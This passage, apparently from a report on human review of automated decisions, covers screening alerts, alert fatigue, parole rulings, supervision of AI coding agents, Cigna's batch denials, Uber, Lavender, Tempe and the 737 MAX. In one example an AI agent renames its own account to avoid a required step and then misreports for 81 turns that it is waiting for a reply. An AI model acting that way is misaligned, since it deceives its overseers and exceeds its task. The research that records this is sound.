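The German results depend heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists decided case by case whether to open the AI viewer, and they used it on a larger share of the easy cases. Before the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between radiologists, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group. The AI group also had more recalls, not fewer: 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. A test with a pretend intervention suggested that the adjustment had removed most of the bias. Still, the randomised Swedish comparison is stronger evidence, and some of the researchers on the German study work for Vara, which makes the software.

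The alerts directed radiologists' time to doubtful cases. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal, 30 seconds on an unlabelled one and 99 seconds on one with an alert. The software couldn't time radiologists who worked without the AI viewer, so the study doesn't show whether the system saved time overall.

When the AI's alert comes after the radiologist's first judgement, the radiologist can first examine the image without being steered towards a particular spot. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment also decided first, but they changed only about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed, while the German radiologists accepted 48% of their alerts. The German system issued an alert only when it rated a mammogram highly suspicious, and radiologists had to respond, so each alert may have been more believable and harder to ignore.

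The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, saw the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted it to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk mammograms and less inclined to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. If 80% of the detected cancers had a score of 10, about 7% of the mammograms with that score would contain a detected cancer, compared with 0.14% of the others. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people will search the first group better but may miss cancers in the second, where each mammogram has one reader instead of two and that reader has been told that cancer is unlikely.

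The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose mammograms scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. But they recalled only 39% of these women.

The trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the marks on the image, which readers switched on after examining the image themselves. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now running the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms to study how it influences radiologists.

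### Cancers that appear between screenings

The interval cancer rate is a better measure of missed cancers than the number of cancers found, because finding more doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer. It counts cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women.

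The difference could easily be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count the new method as no worse if the top of this range stayed below 20% higher, which it did. They can therefore say that cutting the readings by 44% did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but not that it reduced them.

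Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, because only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 might have shown up at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, but finding them raises sensitivity too. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade early type did not increase, which makes it less likely that harmless growths explain the whole gain.

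The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in south-west Sweden, where recall rates are low. The same threshold may send a different share of cases to a second reader elsewhere. Even in the trial, only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, although the manufacturer had set the system to place about a tenth in each score group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service, reports a larger problem of this kind. When 12 sites ran the system on current patients, their mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. A hospital that uses a score as its trigger therefore has to keep checking how many cases the score sends to people.

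### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Alerts are far more frequent in prescribing. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination with another medicine. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

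Reviewers who often override warnings may still be careful, since most warnings are false when faults are rare. For example, a doctor may dismiss a warning about combining two drugs because the patient has taken both safely for years. To judge the overrides, somebody has to review a sample of the cases and decide which warnings deserved action.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to study why clinicians override alerts. They looked at drug alerts and at reminders, such as prompts to offer a test. About a quarter of the drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

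Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a visit. If that effect compounds, increasing the number of reminders from one to four would reduce the likelihood by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

The total amount of work had no such association with acceptance. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders, as would be expected if people simply grew numb to alerts over time. The problem seems to be many prompts at once and prompts that add nothing new, both of which a hospital could reduce without hiring anyone.

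However, these records can't prove that repetition causes the refusals. Doctors have often already rejected a repeated reminder, perhaps for a reason that still holds. Patients who set off many reminders also tend to be sicker, and a doctor with a short appointment may sensibly deal with the most urgent problem first. In both cases, doctors would accept fewer reminders even if they read each one in full.

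### Parole hearings before lunch

The best-known record of tired decision-making comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who paused twice a day to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the meal. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions wears judges down until they prefer the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

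That explanation assumes that early and late cases are alike. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), reported that the order was not random. Boards tried to hear all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners win parole less often, so approvals would fall towards the end of a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

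Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who planned their time this way and never got tired, and their approval rate also dropped before breaks. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, though his simulation doesn't rule out a smaller one.

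Parole records are also weaker evidence about accuracy than screening records. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to recall a woman, but no comparable test shows which prisoners should have gone free. Even if fatigue did cause the refusals, the records wouldn't show whether the judges were too harsh before lunch or too lenient after it.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) tested for decision fatigue among staff at a Swedish telephone health line. Unlike court cases, the calls were not scheduled around lawyers and lunch breaks. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not search the data for whichever pattern looked most like fatigue. They found no evidence that decisions changed as decision fatigue would predict.

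The health line records are a better test than those from the parole boards, but they cover only one kind of work. A nurse on the telephone talks to a new person every few minutes, whereas someone checking automated rulings may see the same form all day. The result therefore provides little support for requiring reviewers to stop after a fixed number of decisions, and almost no evidence about monitoring a screen on which nothing happens.

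### From approving each step to watching the whole

AI agents leave detailed records of when people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default but could switch on full auto-approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the program does between starting and stopping.

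Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Lawyers call this moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused few dangerous commands, so giving up individual approvals may not reduce safety much. But the February study doesn't measure whether the interruptions came in time or how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

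Several other things could raise the interruption rate. Experienced users may take on harder projects, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Turns without approval prompts may also last longer, which leaves more time to interrupt them. The experienced group is also unusual, because the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the program or had a bad accident with it may have stopped long before reaching 750 sessions.

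The reasons for interrupting were often unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% gave the program missing technical information or corrected it, and 17% occurred because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. A rising count of interruptions is therefore only a rough measure of how well people oversee the work. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

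The program also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval in 11%. This form of deferral works only if the system detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic notes that the program may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, so a user who relies on interrupting may not have time to read what the program is doing before it finishes. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. To supervise one of these, a user would have to keep watch for longer than Mackworth's volunteers could before their performance declined.

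Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, which is probably an overestimate, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be ones that a later review could not undo, such as sending an email to a customer.

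### Ten steps at a time

Companies seem to give the agents they deploy less autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build and run such systems and found that 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

A ten-step limit restricts how far an agent can go unchecked, but the time and risk involved vary because one step might be looking up a date and the next deleting a customer's account. Many of the agents may also have had tasks that needed no more than ten steps, so we can't tell from the figure how many developers chose the limit for safety. The answers came from developers, and those whose agents had failed and gone out of service would have had less reason to take part.

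Research on failed runs gives some idea of what a person might find at the tenth step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effects became visible after a further 67% of the run. In a run of 33 steps, the error would occur at about step six and the failure would become visible at about step 28, so a check at step ten would come after the mistake but well before its effects were obvious.

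The person might not notice the error. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer would have to find the same evidence in the log, much as players of the browser game had to. An AI model did the tracing. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a check would interrupt a run that was going well.

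Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who checked every ten steps could have stopped it early in the wait, but would still have had to restore the account's name, because the agent had changed it before it began to wait.

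## Cases in which the time for review was too short

In two months of 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. ProPublica found the figures in internal company records and published them in 2023 with another news organisation, The Capitol Forum.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, doctors called medical directors did this. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", triggered the reviews. It checked whether the patient's condition was on a list of those for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the program sent the claim to a medical director for rejection. Former employees said the doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the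 patients' files. One recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

One medical director rejected about 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average pace. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, the work of some 30 full-time doctors over the same two months. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, said that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors.

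The cost of review, not a backlog, seems to explain why Cigna's doctors had so little time for each claim. An ordinary rejection, with checks by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so the company used to pay those claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more rejections a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. A full review could easily have cost more than that, so rejecting these claims apparently made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on them.

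The records show how fast the doctors worked but not how many rejections were wrong. Appeals are a poor measure of that number, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. According to PBS, customers of American insurers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one patient who did appeal. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, calling the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor evidently looked at the records and still decided poorly, so more time per case might not have been enough.

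Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The company declined to give further details. Muney, however, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases.

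Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews had broken the law.

### Reviewers whose work Uber could not show

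The ride-hailing company Uber also said that people had reviewed its automated decisions to close drivers' accounts for fraud. Software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud and alerted a risk team in Kraków. According to Uber, team members then investigated, and two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. Four drivers who had lost their accounts argued in court that software alone had made the decisions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone.

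The first court accepted Uber's claim that the two employees' investigation amounted to "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's summary of the ruling. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this finding for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in Fountain Court Chambers' translation.

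The appeal judges looked for signs that a person could have changed the outcome, and neither side had to prove how many minutes the employees spent on a case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and it presented no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court considered enough to make human intervention plausible.

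An interview is better evidence of review than a signature, because it can bring in facts that the software doesn't have. A driver accused of taking a detour to raise the fare might explain that the road was closed. Still, an employee could hold an interview with no intention of changing the decision. The ruling also doesn't show whether the three drivers had committed fraud.

The dispute over what Uber had to tell the drivers continued. In October 2023 a district court found that the company had not given two of them the explanation the appeal court had ordered, and had incurred €584,000 in penalties. ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, said in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more information about its human review but not about the automated part of the decision. Uber argued that it had to protect its security and trade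 secrets.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber nearly €825 million over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Some were temporary blocks on drivers suspected of fraud, and others were temporary or permanent removals for low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, describes the Dutch authority's finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas the judges in 2023 had dealt with human reviewers who had no proven effect.

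Uber said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

A company may have good reason to block an account before investigating, since fraud can continue while an employee reads the file. But the driver stops earning immediately, so even a careful review comes too late to prevent the first lost fares and can only limit how long the loss continues.

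### Twenty seconds for each target

Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported a graver example in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza described to him a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All six spoke anonymously, so their accounts are hard for outsiders to check.

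In their account, the army used Lavender's output to choose people to bomb, and intelligence officers had to approve each suspected junior militant before a strike. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each and handled dozens a day. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so the check was mainly to make sure that the person was a man, for example by listening to a recording of his voice.

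The officers said that the army had adopted this procedure after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. They said that the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. Confirming that the target was a man could catch some of these errors, but it couldn't identify a male civilian whose phone or habits resembled a militant's, however long the officer spent on it.

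The army could also generate more suspects by lowering the rating it required, and the officers described pressure from their superiors to supply more targets. By their account, the army controlled both the number of cases and how thoroughly each was checked. Approving 50 names a day at 20 seconds each would have taken only about 17 minutes, so lack of working time alone doesn't explain why the checks were so short.

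The army denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that the tool was a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and military rules. The 20-second figure comes from an officer's recollection of his own work, so it is weaker evidence of how a whole workforce behaved than Cigna's 1.2-second average, which comes from company records.

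### A warning a fifth of a second before impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A woman sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

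| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay before acting |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

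Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take control. But the operator heard no alert until the delay was over, and by then the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too close for any driver to prevent the crash.

But the operator was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's supervision. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB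 also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency.

Uber therefore relied more on the operator's attention while weakening two ways of maintaining it. A second person might have noticed that the operator was looking down, and regular checks of the recordings might have revealed a habit before it caused a death.

Uber suspended its road tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family. When it resumed limited testing that December, it put two people in each car and monitored them more closely. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

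### Pilots who were expected to react within seconds

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop MCAS by countering the movement with switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds later.

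Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots facing such a fault would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the column, and relieve the force by adjusting the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface. If the movement continued, they were expected to follow a memorised procedure to switch off the motor that drove the stabiliser. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

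In its safety recommendations of September 2019, the NTSB identified a flaw in how Boeing had tested its assumptions. In the simulator, Boeing had made the stabiliser move without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the test pilots had only one problem to deal with. The pilots on the crashed flights also had a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. They had to work out which of these signs mattered while the plane kept pitching down.

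A pilot who responds within four seconds to a single fault may need much longer when several alarms point to different causes. Takeover-time experiments may also underestimate the time people need if volunteers know roughly what is coming. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require Boeing to account for all the alerts a fault could set off wherever the company had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also called for better methods of testing such assumptions and for displays that help pilots identify the most important problem.

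The pilots had several minutes in total, but they had to respond to each nose-down movement within seconds. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, about 11 minutes after take-off. Boeing had left the program out of his manual.

After that crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for switching off the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots did switch it off, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. More time to think would not have given them back the physical control they needed to recover.

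Boeing said it would work with the FAA on the NTSB's recommendations. It also changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the plane's nose rises too high, and never to push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes reduced the need for pilots to respond quickly. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020.

### Whether more time would have been enough

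The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same plane with the same fault and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. The comparison shows that a crew could survive the fault, but it doesn't separate the effect of time from the effects of the extra pilot and the different decision.

The reconstruction from Tempe shows how the failure came about, including the one-second delay and the unchecked recordings, which a count of crashes would miss. But like any case report, it can't show how common such failures are.

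The effect of longer review is only partly clear from the five cases. With five minutes per claim, Cigna's doctors could have opened a file, but they would also have needed permission and a reason to approve payment. In Tempe, an earlier alarm might have saved Herzberg even though the operator was distracted, but nobody can know how quickly the operator would have understood it.

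## How timing and triggers bear on fairness

Human review can catch most of a system's errors and still be unfair, for example if the errors it misses fall mainly on one group or if only people who complain get a review. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) use a legal argument to connect fairness to the timing of review. They ask how far the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems supports fair decisions.

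They give three reasons why a person might make automated decisions fairer. The first is non-discrimination, since a person may notice and correct a system's bias. For example, when software searches airline booking records for possible criminals, a police officer reviews the results before deciding whether to investigate a passenger. The second is accountability. Nobody can sue software, so putting a person or an organisation in charge of it means that somebody has to answer for any harm it causes. The third is empathy, meaning an understanding of someone's circumstances. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student is caring for younger siblings, and extend a deadline that a grading system would enforce.

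The Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Corrêa and colleagues take this to mean continuous oversight from first use until shutdown, because people cannot monitor or halt a system they can access only occasionally. But the Act leaves unclear how long an intervention should last and what should trigger one, a point they credit to Enqvist (2023). Her paper, *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examines who should oversee what, and when, under the Commission's proposal for the Act. It also warns against relying too heavily on providers, the companies that develop the systems, to make oversight possible.

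Corrêa and colleagues argue that too little time weakens non-discrimination and empathy, because a hurried reviewer can't consider whether a decision disadvantages a protected group or look into the affected person's circumstances. They accept that a law covering so many kinds of system couldn't set a number of minutes, but it could have required that overseers have enough time for the system in question.

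Their point about accountability concerns who controls the timing. A hospital might want its doctors to diagnose patients before they see the system's answer, but it can't easily arrange this if the provider's screen shows the answer immediately. The hospital may then be held accountable for the provider's design choice.

The argument rests on legal interpretation and earlier research, and Corrêa and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers with more time discriminate less. Experiments support part of the argument, since Rastogi's volunteers rejected more false predictions when they had more time. But a person could find those errors by examining a single case, which often isn't enough to detect discrimination.

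### Why one file rarely reveals discrimination

In *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, an outline of a doctoral thesis on EU law, Baldini writes that overseers often struggle to detect subtle or systematic bias. One reason may be that a single case can't show a difference in error rates. If a hiring system wrongly rejects 20% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, a recruiter who reviews one woman's rejection may find that it was a mistake, but can't tell whether her gender contributed to it.

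An analyst would need about 290 men and 290 women, all known to be qualified, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A recruiter who reviewed 20 applications from such candidates a day would take about six weeks to see that many, and spending longer on each one wouldn't reveal the pattern sooner.

More time per case could still reduce the harm. If careful review corrected half of the wrong rejections in each group, the rates would fall to 10% and 15%, and the gap between men and women would halve even if nobody had noticed it. But reviewers may not correct the same share of errors for both groups if they have biases of their own.

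### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. They also received a loan in a game and chose how much to repay.

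The researchers used the results to train AI systems that recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version used neither.

They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair system and a third from the generic one. Everyone saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

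Despite that warning, people were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not reduce the preference for Germans.

The advice had this effect although people seldom deferred to it. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, people chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. In the Commission's own accounts of this result, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because advice that slightly shifts thousands of choices in the same direction can reverse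 a weak preference.

People's own preferences also influenced their choices, and did so equally whether they used the fair system, the discriminatory one or neither. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Replacing a discriminatory system with a fair one would therefore remove the system's bias but not the reviewers'.

The payment scheme may have made people less inclined to correct the generic system, since they earned money for picking strong performers and nothing for being fair. Most would have earned more by following either system every time. But real employers can create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

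Gaudeul and colleagues did not vary how long people had for each choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have discriminated more if rushed. But lack of time probably doesn't explain the result, since people had only six facts to read about each applicant and the researchers had warned them about the generic system.

Other experiments suggest that time pressure could increase either kind of bias. Swaroop's volunteers who saw the AI's answer first followed more faulty advice when they were rushed, so rushed reviewers might pass on more of a discriminatory system's bias. Cao's volunteers decided before they saw the AI's answer, and they usually relied on it less when they were rushed. Reviewers who work that way under time pressure might keep their own biases even when the AI's advice is fair.

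None of those recommendations were discriminatory, so both predictions need testing. Researchers could test them directly by giving reviewers the same biased advice but different amounts of time, then counting the corrections for each group of applicants.

Fair review therefore probably requires time, but a reviewer with plenty of time may still discriminate. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they will know when to. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

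The experiment provides less evidence about empathy. Participants thought their main advantage over a machine was the ability to assess an applicant's particular situation, but they had little chance to use it because they had only the same six facts as the system and could not talk to the applicants or ask for an explanation.

### How a confidence threshold distributes review

*Better together?* deals mostly with what happens once a person reviews a case, but many people affected by automated decisions never have their cases reviewed by a person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that overseers under the AI Act can intervene without taking part in every decision. In an office that works this way, the choice of trigger affects which people's cases a reviewer has a chance to correct.

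A low-confidence trigger works only if the system tends to report low confidence when it is wrong, which may be true for some groups but not others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so the software can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It will then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been treated yet. If it classifies these patients as healthy with high confidence, the trigger won't send their X-rays to a doctor.

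Jones and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on five large collections of images and text. Raising the threshold always improved average accuracy on the decisions the system still made itself, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

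The researchers formed these groups by combining the right answer with a misleading cue, such as whether a sentence contained a word like "not", so not all of them were groups of people. The results show that confident errors can cluster in part of the data, but an employer or benefits office would have to check whether they cluster by gender, nationality or disability in its own system.

A group can receive more review than another and still have a smaller share of its errors checked. In a hypothetical benefits office, an automated system decides 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 10% of its decisions are wrong in group A and 30% in group B. Each decision has a score equal to the system's confidence, positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. In this example, the scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the system defers every decision within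 half a standard deviation of zero.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before any review | 100 | 300 |
| Claims deferred to a person | 180 | 338 |
| Wrong decisions among those claims | 63 | 147 |
| Wrong decisions that no person sees | 37 | 153 |
| Share of errors that reach a person | 63% | 49% |

People review almost twice as many claims from group B, but they see only about half of its errors. Even if they corrected every error they saw, group B would go from three times as many wrong decisions as group A to four times as many. The difference would shrink from 200 wrong decisions to 116, so whether deferral has made the system fairer depends on whether the office measures the ratio or the difference. To see 63% of group B's errors, as they do for group A, people would have to review about 45% of its claims.

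Jones and colleagues also proved more generally that, for symmetrical curves like these, deferring more cases makes the system's remaining decisions about a group more accurate if it is right about that group more than half the time. If it is right less than half the time, they become less accurate, because its most confident decisions are the most likely to be wrong. The hair-colour test fits this result, since the system was wrong about most of the worst group before it deferred anything.

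The researchers had more success when they trained the systems to reduce errors in whichever group had the highest error rate. This made accuracy more equal before any deferral, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires training data that records which group each case belongs to, and an office may not have that information. The study also measured only the decisions the systems kept, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers would narrow or widen the gap when they decided the rest.

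A confidence threshold is also a poor way to find people whose circumstances call for empathy. According to a lending study by HIIG, a German internet research institute, human judgement is especially important in ambiguous cases. But a system with less information may assign high confidence to a case that a person would find difficult. Corrêa and colleagues describe an employee who starts missing deadlines after a bereavement. Software that only counts missed deadlines has no record of the death, so the death cannot lower its confidence, and somebody has to tell a manager about it.

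### Scrutiny for some, review on request for others

Human review helps someone whose application a system has wrongly refused, but it can be a burden when it means a fraud investigation. Gaudeul and colleagues list several scandals in which automated decisions led to discrimination, including systems that selected families for investigation over childcare benefits and people for investigation over social security fraud. A risk score used this way can concentrate suspicion on one group even if a person examines every file it selects.

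For example, an office might serve two districts, each with 10,000 claimants, 2% of whom have made a false claim. It uses a risk score to select 1,000 files from the first district and 200 from the second for investigation, but within each district the selection is no better than chance. Investigators find 20 false claims and question 980 honest people in the first district. In the second, they find four false claims and question 196 honest people.

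If the office looks only at the number of false claims it has found, fraud will seem five times as common in the first district. It might then raise the risk scores of people there and investigate even more of them. Dividing the number of false claims found in each district by the number of investigations there would show a rate of 2% in both. More time per file would help investigators clear innocent people, but it wouldn't change who had to go through an investigation.

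Under the GDPR, the people affected can trigger a review themselves. They have a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has serious effects on them, although Baldini notes that the law gives little detail on how the review should work. To use that right, a person has to know that software made the decision, suspect that it was wrong and have the time and confidence to object. If members of one group challenge 20% of wrong refusals and members of another challenge 5%, even perfect reviewers will leave 80% of the errors in place for the first group and 95% for the second.

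The patient who overturned Cigna's refusal was a doctor, so he was better placed than most to object. An office that relied only on requests for review would overlook people who don't complain. But requests can bring in facts, such as a bereavement, that an office relying only on confidence scores would miss.

### Like cases at different places in the queue

Corrêa and colleagues describe individual fairness as giving similar predictions to people with the same attributes. The same standard can apply to human review. Two people with identical claims should have the same chance of a correct decision, whichever comes first in the queue.

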